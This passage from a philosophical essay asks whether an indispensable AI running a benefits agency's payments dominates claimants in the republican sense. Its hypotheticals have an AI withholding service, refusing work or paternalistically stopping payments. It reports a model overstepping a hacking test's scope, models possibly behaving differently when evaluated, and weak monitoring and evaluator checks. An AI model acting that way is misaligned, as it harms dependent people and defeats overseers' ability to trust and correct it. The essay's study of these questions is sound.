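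Neighbours who might one day band together could gain a power to dominate, but they don't yet have it. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) argues that Simpson's objection fails, and Pettit draws on that reply to explain when a group already has a power. In his example, someone walks into a café full of hostile racists. The customers dominate the newcomer if each knows that the others would join in a taunt. If each is hostile but has no idea that the others are, they have the physical means to drive the newcomer out but not, strictly speaking, the power, because an agent must know of a power to have it. Kolodny objects that ignorance is hardly an external constraint, and that the customers will probably find out about one another. Pettit dismisses the first point as irrelevant. He grants the second, but says it shows only that domination is likely to arise, not that it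 already exists.

Lovett calls a group like the first set of customers a latent team, meaning people who have already solved the problem of acting together or are about to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a homeless person who enters an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. Any diner who objects can expect the staff and the other diners to join in. A student who charged the lectern in an ordinary lecture could not expect such support.

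The same distinction suggests a way out of Simpson's dilemma. Citizens with a habit of resisting bad governments may know that others will join them if they resist, which would make them a latent team against the state. They may have no such understanding about attacking a particular neighbour. The villagers who reject caste no longer have such an understanding about the Dalit, so the Dalit is free from their domination.

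Simpson could fairly reply that the Dalit's freedom still depends on what the villagers think. It does, but in a different way from the slave's. Villagers who lose their prejudice also lose the expectation of support that made an attack possible for any of them, whereas a slaveowner who becomes kind can still do everything he could do before, without anyone's help. The reply to Simpson also gives the right answer where Simpson's worry is most serious, since members of a hated minority really are at the mercy of people who know they can count on one another.

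### Which side of the line the AI is on

These replies explain why the claimants are not dominated by every crowd they meet, but they do little to show that an indispensable AI does not dominate them. A single system that runs the agency's payments can stop them now, without anyone else's cooperation. The company that made it can too, because its directors can give the order.

The case is less simple if the AI runs as many separate copies. Suppose each copy handles 1,000 payments a month and 1,900 copies share the work. The clerks could cover for 100 of them, so more than 100 would have to refuse in the same month before anybody went unpaid. That looks like Simpson's story of the three benevolent masters, in which no master is strong enough alone. But copies with the same training will tend to respond to the same situation in the same way, so they may act together without agreeing to. Whether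 they form a latent team would depend on what each copy knows about the others. The maker can switch off all the copies, so it doesn't need them to coordinate.

Drawing the line at existing powers commits republicans to some surprising verdicts. Gerald Gaus imagines a former Soviet general who secretly kept a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s, purely as a hobby. Gaus finds it absurd to say that everyone within range became freer when the general gave the missiles up. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* accepts this conclusion, because the general had a real power that no institution checked, and treats such cases as a sign that existing protections are deficient. Lovett would deny that the general dominated anyone, because he thinks domination requires a social relationship in which people take one another's likely behaviour into account. An indispensable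 AI would meet that condition, since the agency deals with it every day and the claimants' association has it in mind when drafting a report.

Pettit's distinction also helps to date the start of the domination. While the agency still had enough clerks to make all 2 million payments, the AI could have stopped without leaving anyone short, so it might later gain power over the claimants but did not yet have it. It had that power once the agency had let most of those clerks go and the maker knew it, even if the AI itself had not changed.

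## Whether honesty and benevolence limit the power

According to premise 3, the benefits AI keeps its power over the claimants however honest and benevolent it is. Neo-republicans would readily say the same of a slaveowner. But an AI's maker deliberately trains dispositions into it and can test whether the training worked, so a trained character might restrain power in a way that a master's kindness doesn't.

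### The pets of kind owners

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's 1997 definition of domination to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in almost every field, and concludes that people would be its slaves even if it were friendly. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to "keep us as pets", and many later writers on AI have tried to improve the odds by asking how to make a superintelligence friendly to humanity. Sparrow argues that this friendliness would not make people free, just as a dog with a kind owner may have the run of the house but only as long as the owner allows it. He concludes that anyone who thinks such a machine is a real prospect has strong reason to want the research halted.

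Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered only when this was good for us would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. A more promising defence of friendly AI is that it might ask people what they want, listen to their deliberations and then carry out their wishes, much as a civil service carries out the decisions of a parliament. Sparrow finds some merit in this, but holds that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". The powerful must justify what they do in terms that the people affected can accept, and something must stop them if they fail to convince those people. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could outwit any attempt to limit its power, so it might listen to every argument and still do as it liked.

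An AI does not need to be superintelligent to be in this position. Suppose the benefits AI consults the claimants' association before it changes anything, and has always taken the association's advice. If it rejected the advice one day, the association could do nothing more. The agency could switch the AI off, but that would also stop the payments. Dependence gives this AI the kind of power that superior intelligence gives the AI in Sparrow's argument, although the power is less complete because the agency could escape in nine months and Sparrow's pets could not escape at all.

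Sparrow also considers an AI designed from the start to want to serve humanity and never to want to change its own motives. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but holds that people would still be at the mercy of a machine that could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the AI *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and is unsure whether a machine with its desires limited in this way would count as an agent. Fixing an AI's motives would also be dangerous if its idea of people's interests turned out to differ from their own.

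### A perfectly good God

In reply, Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, keeps Sparrow's argument and replaces the friendly AI with God. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition of God as a being that can do anything, knows everything and is free of irrational influences. Swinburne infers that God is perfectly good, since God would always know the best action and nothing could distract God from taking it. People could not control such a being, remove it from power or look it in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow's reasoning is sound, a perfectly good God would dominate everyone, and people who want to be free should hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks anyone who would like there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one, must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

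Luck looks for a reason to say that a friendly AI dominates people but God doesn't, and finds none. Luck instead gives up the premise that people should want to be as free as possible, and suggests that they should want an "optimal" amount of freedom. So the comparison does little to weaken premise 3. Someone could accept everything Luck writes and still believe that a benevolent AI dominates the people who depend on it, and a republican without religious hopes could accept that God would dominate people too.

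One part of Luck's discussion does bear on premise 3, because it makes Sparrow's "could not" easier to take seriously. Most people cannot genuinely want to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less than full agents. Swinburne conceives of God as unable to form any immoral desire. An AI that could not want to abandon people might likewise be a real agent with a real character, even though it would be unable to turn against anyone.

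Even this degree of goodness would not remove all the power that worries republicans. Swinburne's God could never turn spiteful, but could still overrule people for their own good. Luck quotes a passage in which Pettit treats such paternalism as a clear example of domination, because the helper acts on their own interpretation of someone else's interests. An AI incapable of malice might stop a claimant's payments after concluding that the claimant was spending the money on alcohol. Even if the AI were right about the claimant's health, the claimant would have had no say in the decision.

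God and an AI also differ in whether anyone can change their goodness, which Luck's comparison leaves out. A company made the AI good and can redo that work with different aims, whereas God's goodness follows from what God is, so nobody installed it or can revise it.

### External checks and phobias

Pettit set out his requirement most strictly in 2012, in *On the People's Terms*. In a passage that Simpson quotes, he writes that only "external checks" can contain one agent's domination of another. These checks must remove the option of interfering, replace it with another, or put it "cognitively off the menu". A belief that interference is wrong does none of these, because someone who holds it might still interfere out of weakness of will or malice.

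Simpson illustrates the difference between control and goodwill with someone who, to drink less, gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. Making the drinker wait a day restricts the drinker's choice, but on the drinker's own terms. If the friend imposes the same delay out of concern for the drinker's health and not because of the agreement, the friend dominates the drinker, even though the friend means well and the wait is equally long in both cases.

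Simpson cites a 2008 essay in which Pettit also accepts a check inside the powerful agent if it is disabling, "as a phobia is". For example, a landlord might fear confrontation so much that he could not evict a tenant even if he wanted to. His tenants would be safe from a change in his wishes. But a landlord who thinks evictions are cruel could evict someone on the day he stopped thinking so. It may seem perverse that a phobia should free the tenants when a conscience doesn't, but this follows from the robustness requirement, which concerns what would happen if the landlord wanted something else.

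Luck's ordinary person who cannot want to torture a child is harder to place. This person is physically able to do it and doesn't struggle with an urge and fail to act on it, as the phobic landlord might. Yet it would be odd to describe the restraint as a view they happen to hold and might soon drop. Pettit's contrast works best for the extremes of shallow kindness and disabling fear. A very deep and stable character, which the makers of a benevolent AI would presumably be aiming for, lies somewhere between them.

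### Trained character

Training is not an external check on an AI merely because it comes from outside the AI. Suppose a slaveowner is gentle because his parents brought him up strictly to be so, but they are no longer around to correct him. If he turned cruel, his slaves would suffer straight away. No republican would think them freer than the slaves of a man who became gentle by himself.

If an AI's maker still monitors it and would retrain it at the first sign of reluctance to pay, the AI faces a real external check, but the maker controls that check. On Pettit's account, as Simpson summarizes it, a power stops being dominating when its holder can use it only on terms that the affected person imposes. The claimants impose no terms on the training. If the maker's directors decided to stop the payments, the same monitoring and retraining would help them do so.

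How far training limits the AI's own power depends on the kind of restraint it produces. The AI might be able to withhold payments but unwilling to, it might be psychologically unable to, or its situation might make withholding technically impossible.

| The AI is... | What keeps the payments going? | What if the AI came to want to stop them? | Who could undo the restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able but unwilling | Its wish to help | They would stop | The maker, by retraining it, or the AI, by changing its mind |
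| Psychologically unable | An incapacity to refuse, or even to consider refusing | They would continue | The maker, by retraining it |
| Technically unable | Something outside the AI | They would continue | Whoever controls that outside thing |

Premise 3 is true of an AI that is merely unwilling to withhold service, so such an AI is still like the kindly master. Present-day training does not seem to guarantee much more than unwillingness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model trained by the company went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations.

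An AI that was psychologically unable to refuse service would be like the phobic landlord, and Pettit would have to say that it does not dominate the claimants. This would be a real exception to premise 3, but an AI that could refuse nothing would also carry out an order to profile claimants unfairly. If its maker left it able to refuse for good reasons, the AI would have to judge which reasons were good, and a mistake could leave a claimant unable to pay the rent. An outside observer would also struggle to tell whether the AI was unable to refuse or only very firmly unwilling, since both would produce the same unbroken record of payments.

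The exception would not help the claimants much in any case, because the incapacity would last only as long as the maker wanted it to. A phobia can take years of therapy to overcome, and the landlord's tenants would probably notice him changing, but the maker could replace every copy of the AI with a retrained version overnight. The incapacity would mean that the AI does not dominate the claimants, but the maker still might.

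Technical inability is the most dependable of the three for many dangerous actions. An AI without access to a bank account, for example, cannot empty it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists safety measures that include sandboxing, which confines a model to a closed-off part of a computer system, and classifiers that block some of its actions. But these measures only prevent an AI from acting, so they cannot stop it from withholding service, which it does by not acting. Halting the payments would be technically impossible for the benefits AI only if something else were ready to make them, and then the AI would no longer be indispensable.

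### What honesty adds

For a republican, neither the AI's benevolence towards the claimants nor its honesty removes its power to interfere by itself. An honest AI does not mislead the agency about its work, but it still has the power to do so unless somebody can check its reports, and Pettit counts misrepresenting an option as a form of interference.

Honesty makes the power easier to live with. The claimants' association could ask the AI whether it would stop the payments over a critical report. If it said no and members had good grounds to believe it, they would have less reason to soften the report. The agency could ask what would make the AI withdraw, and when. Even three months' warning would reduce the missed payments from 16.2 million to 10.8 million, because the agency could start switching suppliers while the AI was still working.

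An AI can only report what it believes about itself, however, and it may be wrong about how it would behave in unfamiliar circumstances. It also cannot vouch for its maker or for the version that replaces it. If it honestly said it would withhold service over a critical report, the claimants would be better informed but no freer, since they would know exactly what to avoid writing. Similarly, a slave may take comfort in having a frank master, who is easier to please than a moody one, but frankness does not limit the master's power.

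An honest AI could also promise to keep paying. By the standard of invited reliance, a promise would make a sudden stop more clearly an interference, because people would have arranged their lives around it. But they would have no way to enforce the promise. The case of the friend with the key raises a similar difficulty for Pettit, since the drinker also relies on someone to keep a promise. Perhaps the answer is that a drinker whose friend broke the agreement could force the cabinet open or buy another bottle, whereas claimants have nowhere else to get the rent money.

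### Checking an AI's character from outside

So far the AI's good character has been part of the invented case, but in practice someone would have to find out whether the AI had it. A recent attempt to judge the character of real models began with Anthropic's August 2026 report, which argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning aims or tendencies in a model that its maker did not intend. Part of the argument was that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally was very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing. But the company acknowledged that its models might recognize evaluations more often than it believed, and that their tendencies might change suddenly as models grew larger.

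METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess agreed with the report that the risk was low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

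The review was about catastrophes, and its main ground for reassurance was that a model may be too weak to cause one. This does not reassure the benefits agency, because even a weak model can stop working. The agency would have to rely on the AI's character, for which the reviewers found the thinnest evidence.

Better test results might not settle the matter either. Newer models later behaved better than the one that had gone out of bounds in the hacking test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether the newer models had improved through training or had detected that they were being evaluated. A slave who saw the master only when guests were present would have the same trouble judging the master's kindness.

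Suppose researchers solved these problems and could correctly certify that an AI would never withhold its service. The claimants could then be confident about their rent, and the agency could sensibly spend less on emergency plans. Carter and Kramer would see this as good evidence that the claimants were free. For a republican, the claimants would be like slaves whose master had passed an infallible test of kindness. They could use the certificate to predict what the AI would do, but it would not give them control, because they would still have no way to respond if the AI did otherwise.

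An evaluator could also provide some control if its findings had consequences. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts that METR is independent enough, because it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies.

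The terms of METR's work give Gyges's main point some support. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove parts of it, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published just over two weeks later, Anthropic gave the evaluators far more access. But it redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions, but readers could check only as much of the reasoning as Anthropic allowed them to see.

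Gyges may underrate the effect of publicity. A company that lets evaluators in and then hides a bad result risks its reputation, and Pettit's eyeball test allows for this kind of restraint. This risk is an external check of a sort, although a company whose customers cannot leave may worry less about its reputation. If METR found that the next version of the benefits AI was less devoted to its work, it could warn the agency, but the agency would still need nine months to switch.

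## Who holds the power and who is subject to it

The benefits AI could stop work because it refused to go on, because its maker withdrew it, or because a government ordered the maker to withdraw it. Premise 4 requires that at least one of these three be an agent with the power to stop the payments. It also requires that an agent be able to dominate the claimants through that power, even though the AI works for an agency and most claimants have never dealt with the AI directly.

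### What makes an AI an agent

Neo-republicans usually hold that only agents can dominate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains agency as a general ability to act intentionally on one's beliefs and desires. People disagree about whether any AI has beliefs or desires. Pettit's 2026 paper gives a test that is easier to apply to software because it concerns what a system can do. Under this test, a system is an agent if it can bring about some goal fairly reliably as its surroundings change, guided by its representations of those surroundings.

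Pettit then distinguishes plan-making agents from plan-taking ones. A plan-making agent works out what to do in an open range of situations, as a local council does when it looks for ways to make roads, schools and beaches safer. A plan-taking agent has a ready response to each of a limited number of situations. Pettit's example is a team of lifesavers with one plan for a swimmer caught in a rip current and another for a swimmer with cramp. Both can dominate; the lifesavers, for example, would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

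Pettit has people and groups in mind, but the test also fits the benefits AI. Suppose a bank rejects a payment, and the AI checks the account number, writes to the claimant and then arranges a cheque. If nobody gave it a procedure for rejected payments, it is a plan-making agent. An older program that looks up each error code in a list of remedies might be a plan-taking one. The test may seem too broad, since a thermostat also pursues a goal, guided by a reading of the room's temperature. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, goes further and accepts that an algorithmic system is an agent in a broad sense because it changes state depending on who interacts with it. But Maas also treats talk of a technology dominating anyone as shorthand, because people build and use the system.

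The thermostat fails Pettit's other condition, that the holder of a power must know about it. To meet this condition, the benefits AI would have to know that it handles most of the agency's payments and that the agency has nobody to take them over. Knowing that it can refuse a claim isn't enough, since a clerk could process the claim instead. A copy with access to the agency's staffing figures could work out both facts, but a copy that sees one claim at a time might know neither.

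Suppose the agency's director, worried about payments over the winter, adds a line to the AI's instructions saying that nearly 2 million people have nothing else to rely on. Under this condition in Pettit's account, the line may give the AI a power over the claimants that it didn't have the day before. Oddly, the agency could apparently have kept the claimants free of the AI by leaving the line out. Pettit would presumably answer, as he answers Kolodny about the racists in the café, that the facts will probably come out and that domination was therefore likely all along. That seems right, but a claimant who wants to know whether the AI is their master would then have to find out what it has been told.

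The maker meets both conditions more easily than the AI does. A company is clearly an agent that makes plans, and it would know how much the agency depends on it unless the agency had bought the service through a reseller. The part of premise 4 about who holds the power is therefore fairly safe, though it is much less certain that the AI itself is the holder.

### Copies that refuse together

If many copies of the AI share the agency's work, no single copy can leave a claimant unpaid by refusing to work, so any power over the claimants would have to belong to the copies as a group.

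Pettit argues that a group that is able to do something together may be unable to do the opposite. Drivers who follow the rules of the road avoid collisions together, but they cannot attack cyclists together, because they have no plan that gives each driver a part and lets each expect the others to play theirs. For the same reason, they cannot jointly stop following the rules. By this reasoning, copies of an AI that reliably pay claims may have no power as a group to stop, even if each could easily refuse the claim it is handling.

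The maker could change this by training every copy to refuse in certain cases. Suppose each copy will stop work if the agency tells it to profile claimants unlawfully, and each knows that the others will do the same. The copies then have a ready plan, much as the lifesavers do, and the agency cannot order the profiling without losing the payments. But the plan gives the copies no way to punish a critical report. If the maker had instead trained them to refuse any instruction that would do serious harm, they would have to judge for themselves what counted as serious, and their power would look more like that of lifesavers who decide as they please who may swim.

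Copies of an AI may also predict one another more easily than people can. A customer in Pettit's café has to guess what the other customers think of the newcomer, but a copy that knows it has the same training as the others can consider what it would do itself, which may give it good reason to expect the others to do the same. It could still be wrong if the others had received different instructions or handled different claims.

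### Domination without a dominator

Suppose instead that the copies know nothing about one another, and a quirk of their training makes each refuse to work unless the agency keeps its old claim form. Nobody at the maker intended this or knows about it. The agency has to keep the form, but on the standard view no agent has power over the agency. Pettit has written that a dominating party "cannot just be a system or network or whatever".

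In *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*, Jaarte argues that people can dominate someone together without forming any kind of agent. In Jaarte's main example, Alice and Andy own chemical plants upstream from Bart, a fisherman. Waste from one plant would be harmless, but waste from both would poison the fish. Without consulting each other, Alice and Andy each tell Bart that they will stop dumping only if he covers the $1,000 monthly cost of disposal. Bart pays one of them. Neither could have forced him to pay, because he could have paid the other, and they may not even know of each other. Jaarte thinks that Bart still fails the eyeball test, and that he would feel neither more nor less free if the two had decided jointly.

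Bart might pay more if Alice and Andy acted as one, because together they could demand as much as his fishing was worth to him, whereas separately each has a reason to undercut the other. But he would have to pay somebody either way to keep his living, so Jaarte seems right that their lack of coordination doesn't make him free. The agency is in a similar position with the copies that insist on the old form. Jaarte's collectives are made up of people, however, and extending the idea to copies of an AI would require treating each copy as more than a faulty machine.

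Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan move further from the standard view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they connect domination with people's unequal standing under laws, norms and customs, and think these structures can themselves dominate. Gädeke imagines a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South and robs an elderly slaveowner. For the moment he has an uncontrolled power to interfere, but it would be strange to call him the dominator, because his society still treats him as property and would side with his victim. Gädeke calls his power merely opportunistic.

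In the case of the benefits agency, this view implies that an AI the law treats as property might hold a whole ministry to ransom without dominating it, because the AI would lack the necessary standing. The company that owned the AI would have that standing. The view also implies that if officials and neighbours look down on people who live on benefits and ignore their complaints, claimants may already have been dominated when clerks made all the payments. In that case, replacing the AI with clerks would do little for them.

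Maas argues that domination by AI is rooted in the structure of the economy, where markets leave companies relatively free to develop and deploy new systems before the public has any control over them. The nineteenth-century writers whom Alex Gourevitch calls labour republicans similarly complained that workers who owned no land or tools had to submit to a boss, even if they could choose which one. If agencies can no longer do their work without AI, each of them may likewise have to submit to a provider.

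Pettit and Lovett would answer that structures make domination possible but that agents do the dominating. This seems the better way to describe the power to withhold service from the benefits agency, because a law or contract has to bind somebody, and a market can't be sued. But the structural theories explain why replacing a domineering provider might change little, which the standard view can miss. If the agency had to hire another provider on the same terms, the new one would have the same power over it, and the claimants would be in much the same position as before.

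### Three hands on the switch

The payments continue only while the AI is willing to make them, the maker is willing to supply the AI, and no government with authority over the maker forbids it. In Pettit's image of the open door, the claimants face three doorkeepers in a row, and the AI's goodwill does not restrain the maker or the government.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including some of Anthropic's own employees. It did not require a general shutdown (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*), but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

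According to Anthropic's account in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the government acted because it was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The department had lifted the controls by the end of the month. Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

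American customers lost Fable 5 that June because of decisions by both the government and Anthropic, not because the model refused to serve them. The government's order did not cover these customers, but Anthropic presumably would not have acted without it. Anthropic's other models remained available, so many customers probably had an alternative. If the benefits agency's AI had been off for the same 19 days, with payments falling due evenly through the month, the clerks would have been unable to make about 1.14 million payments.

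A government can also stop service by restricting the customer instead of the supplier. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story on the company's prospectus, reports that in February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Department of Defense also designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that measures like the June restrictions could happen again. An agency that depended on the models would have lost them in February by order of its own government, even though Anthropic was still willing to supply them and the models would still have responded to its requests.

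Roman republicans called domination by private parties *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*. A government's power to shut down a maker's models can protect people from the maker and still expose them to the government. Pettit wants citizens to control state power together, through elections, courts, a free press and protest. His test for whether they have enough control is that people who lose out from a public decision should have good reason to think of it as tough luck, meaning that the system, working properly, would have produced the same decision even if the authorities had borne them no ill will.

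Claimants who lost their payments through a government order could not easily apply this test if the government kept its reasons secret. Courts might force it to explain, and voters could punish it later. Claimants in another country would be worse off. Suppose the benefits agency is in Portugal and its AI comes from an American company. The claimants cannot vote in American elections, and even a procedure that gave every American a fair say would give them no share in controlling the power they are subject to, so for them an American export order is closer to a master's decision than to tough luck.

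### Whose will the maker follows

Kolodny remarks that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". The same is true of an AI company, whose will has to come from the people in it. Anthropic described who these people are in its case when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's board of directors. Once the sale is complete, a company belonging to the seven co-founders would hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that the trust had four trustees and one empty seat at the time. The founders' share of the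 votes does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own, so they could give away 98 per cent of their shares without losing it. This voting power ends once fewer than three of them have been members of their company for 90 days.

Eleven people would make the final decision on who runs Anthropic, and they might choose well. The trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a health charity, and Anthropic intends them to have no financial stake in their decisions. A republican would see them as something like a panel of well-chosen guardians. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning to public shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Even if every benefits claimant bought a share, ordinary shareholders as a group could never cast more than 49.9 per cent of the votes.

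Anthropic's legal form gives dependent people a slightly better claim. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Claimants who relied on its models for their rent would surely count as materially affected. But the directors would do the balancing, and claimants would have no part in choosing or removing them, so the duty would not give claimants the control that Pettit requires.

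### From the AI to the claimant

If Pettit is right that the domination of a collective body matters only because of its effect on individuals, the agency's dependence on the AI is a republican concern because of the people who could go hungry or lose their homes. The AI's power affects them through the decisions of the agency's own officials.

Suppose the AI stops and the clerks can pay only one claimant in ten. Unless a law or a published rule settles the order, the officials are largely free to choose who gets paid, so claimants have reason to keep on good terms with them as well. The AI's withdrawal gives the officials an arbitrary power that they did not have while every claimant was being paid. Maas divides the people around an AI system into those who develop and deploy it and those whom it affects. The agency belongs in both groups, since it deploys the AI on its claimants and is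 itself at the mercy of the maker.

The effects can also spread from one liberty to another. Maas discusses an American system for predicting healthcare needs that consistently scored black patients too low, so they did not get the care they needed. Someone who goes untreated may then be unable to take a job. The harm in that case came from a system that was running, but a claimant whose payments stop could similarly lose a home and then a job.

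*Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas 2025) concludes that AI systems dominate all citizens of modern digital societies, because basic liberties increasingly depend on systems that nobody can effectively hold to account. This may be true of systems that everybody has to use, such as one that handled all identity checks. It is harder to accept for the benefits AI, because a citizen with a secure job and no claim has no payment for the AI to stop. Such a citizen might need benefits one day, but for Pettit that is only a risk of domination. Some citizens may be close enough to losing their jobs that the difference between risking domination and being dominated is little comfort.

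### Whether a dependent state can protect its citizens

Pettit says the state should protect citizens from private power. He compares good laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being in the blood. He adds that people can have a complaint against the state for failing to protect them even when nobody is to blame. The claimants could therefore complain to their government about the AI's power over them without accusing the AI or its maker of any wrong.

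But the government may need the AI too. Suppose the legislature is considering a bill requiring AI providers to give nine months' notice before they withdraw a public service. The maker signals that it would leave before the bill took effect. Ministers who expect 16.2 million missed payments may well drop the bill, or might never have introduced it if they had foreseen the threat.

Jaarte describes governments in this position with respect to investors. When a government plans to raise corporate taxes, investors may signal that they will move their money abroad, and the fear of a recession can make the government give up a policy that most voters support. Jaarte cites François Mitterrand's French government, which reversed many of the economic policies it had promised in 1981. Capital flight played a central part in that reversal. Investors rarely act as one, so Jaarte needs a new theory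 to call this domination. The maker of an indispensable AI is a single company, so Pettit's ordinary definition of domination is enough.

Jaarte also explains how power over one thing becomes power over other things. A landlord who can evict a tenant at will, in a country without secret ballots, can tell the tenant how to vote. Similarly, a maker that can stop benefit payments has some power over any AI law the government might pass, including laws meant to protect claimants.

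In 2026, the American government barred its own agencies from using Anthropic's models and later forced the company to withdraw two of them from foreigners. These were orders to stop, which a government can give without hardship only if it can manage without the service. A government that depends on an AI needs the power to make the service continue, and for that it needs the cooperation of the people who run it. The American orders therefore do not show that states have little to fear from AI companies.

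A state can protect its citizens if it acts early enough. While the agency had enough clerks to make every payment, the legislature could have passed the same bill and ignored the maker's threat to leave. Once the clerks have gone, a law already in force may still restrain the maker if the maker expects the state to enforce it. That expectation depends partly on what else runs on the same AI. Pettit thinks that protection against the state requires separate centres of power that can check one another, above all independent courts. If the courts used the benefits agency's AI to manage their cases, they would remain independent of ministers, but the maker could stop both the courts and the agency on the same day.

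## Dependence and the cost of leaving

If the benefits agency could have another AI running by tomorrow morning, the maker's threat to withdraw service would frighten nobody. But according to Premise 5, the people who depend on the service cannot leave the arrangement without losses they could not bear. The agency can change suppliers, though slowly. A claimant has no say in which AI handles the claim and could avoid it only by giving up the money or perhaps moving to another country.

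### Dependence and power

Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* defines domination as dependence on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over the dependent person or group. The more dependent people are, the worse the domination, and the cost of leaving measures their dependence. For example, someone who could easily find an equally good job probably depends too little on their present employer to be dominated, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Civic Republican Medical Ethics* also counts the risk and feasibility of leaving. Leaving doesn't have to be impossible, since an unreasonably high cost is enough, according to Blunt (2015) in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*.

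Dependence without arbitrary power is not domination. O'Shea sees nothing inherently wrong with a caring relationship that is very hard to leave, as long as the carer cannot give or refuse care at will.

Lovett's early theory treats power over someone and that person's dependence as separate conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a doubt from Pansardi, who suggests that one party's power may simply come from controlling something the other can't get elsewhere. A slaveowner who will kill any slave who runs away illustrates the connection between power and dependence. Leaving would mean death for the slave only because of the owner's power.

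Pansardi seems right about withheld service. An AI that could break into bank accounts would have power over people who had never used it, whereas an AI that can only stop working has power only over people who cannot replace it in time. Premise 1 already required that people be unable to replace the service in time, so premise 5 adds less than it first appears to.

### Adding up the exit cost

An institution's exit cost consists of the service lost during the switch, the expense of switching, any lasting loss of quality, and the risk that the replacement fails. The lost service is the easiest to count. If service stopped suddenly, 16.2 million payments would go unmade before the agency could switch.

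Adding the four parts together requires a common unit. Suppose that each late payment costs a claimant $100 in fees and borrowing, even if the money eventually arrives, and that the agency spends $60 million on the change. For its first five years, the new AI pays late on one more claim in 200 than the old one did, or 9,500 extra late payments a month. The new AI also has a 1 in 10 chance of not working at all, in which case the agency has to spend another $60 million and wait another nine months.

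| | The AI stops without warning | The AI leaves after nine months' notice | The AI stays until a replacement works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service lost during the change | $1,620 million | $0 | $0 |
| Expense of the change | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Lasting loss of quality | $57 million | $57 million | $57 million |
| Risk of failure | $168 million | $168 million | $6 million |
| **Exit cost** | **$1,905 million** | **$285 million** | **$123 million** |

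Notice removes most of the burden of switching, but the agency has no fallback if the new AI fails after the old one has gone. Switching is least burdensome when the old AI keeps working until the new one has proved reliable.

The agency, the claimants and the replacement are the same in all three columns. Only the maker's conduct differs, and it changes the exit cost by a factor of about 15. An agency that wants to leave will aim for the cost in the last column, but that requires the maker's cooperation. If the maker is free to cut off service on the day the agency advertises for another supplier, a prudent agency has to budget for the cost in the first column. The maker's power to withhold service therefore also lets it decide how much leaving costs.

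The dollar figures do not show how much losses vary between claimants. A claimant with savings might lose nothing from a late payment, while one who is evicted loses far more than $100.

None of these figures depends on what the agency pays for the AI, and they would be the same if the maker gave the service away. At a fee of $1 per payment, a sudden stop would cost as much as 83 years of fees. A low price may help create the dependence, since a cheap system gives an agency more reason to let its clerks go. An official would be wrong to class the contract as minor because it takes up little of the budget, since a service can be both cheap and essential, as tap water is.

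### The case for easy exit

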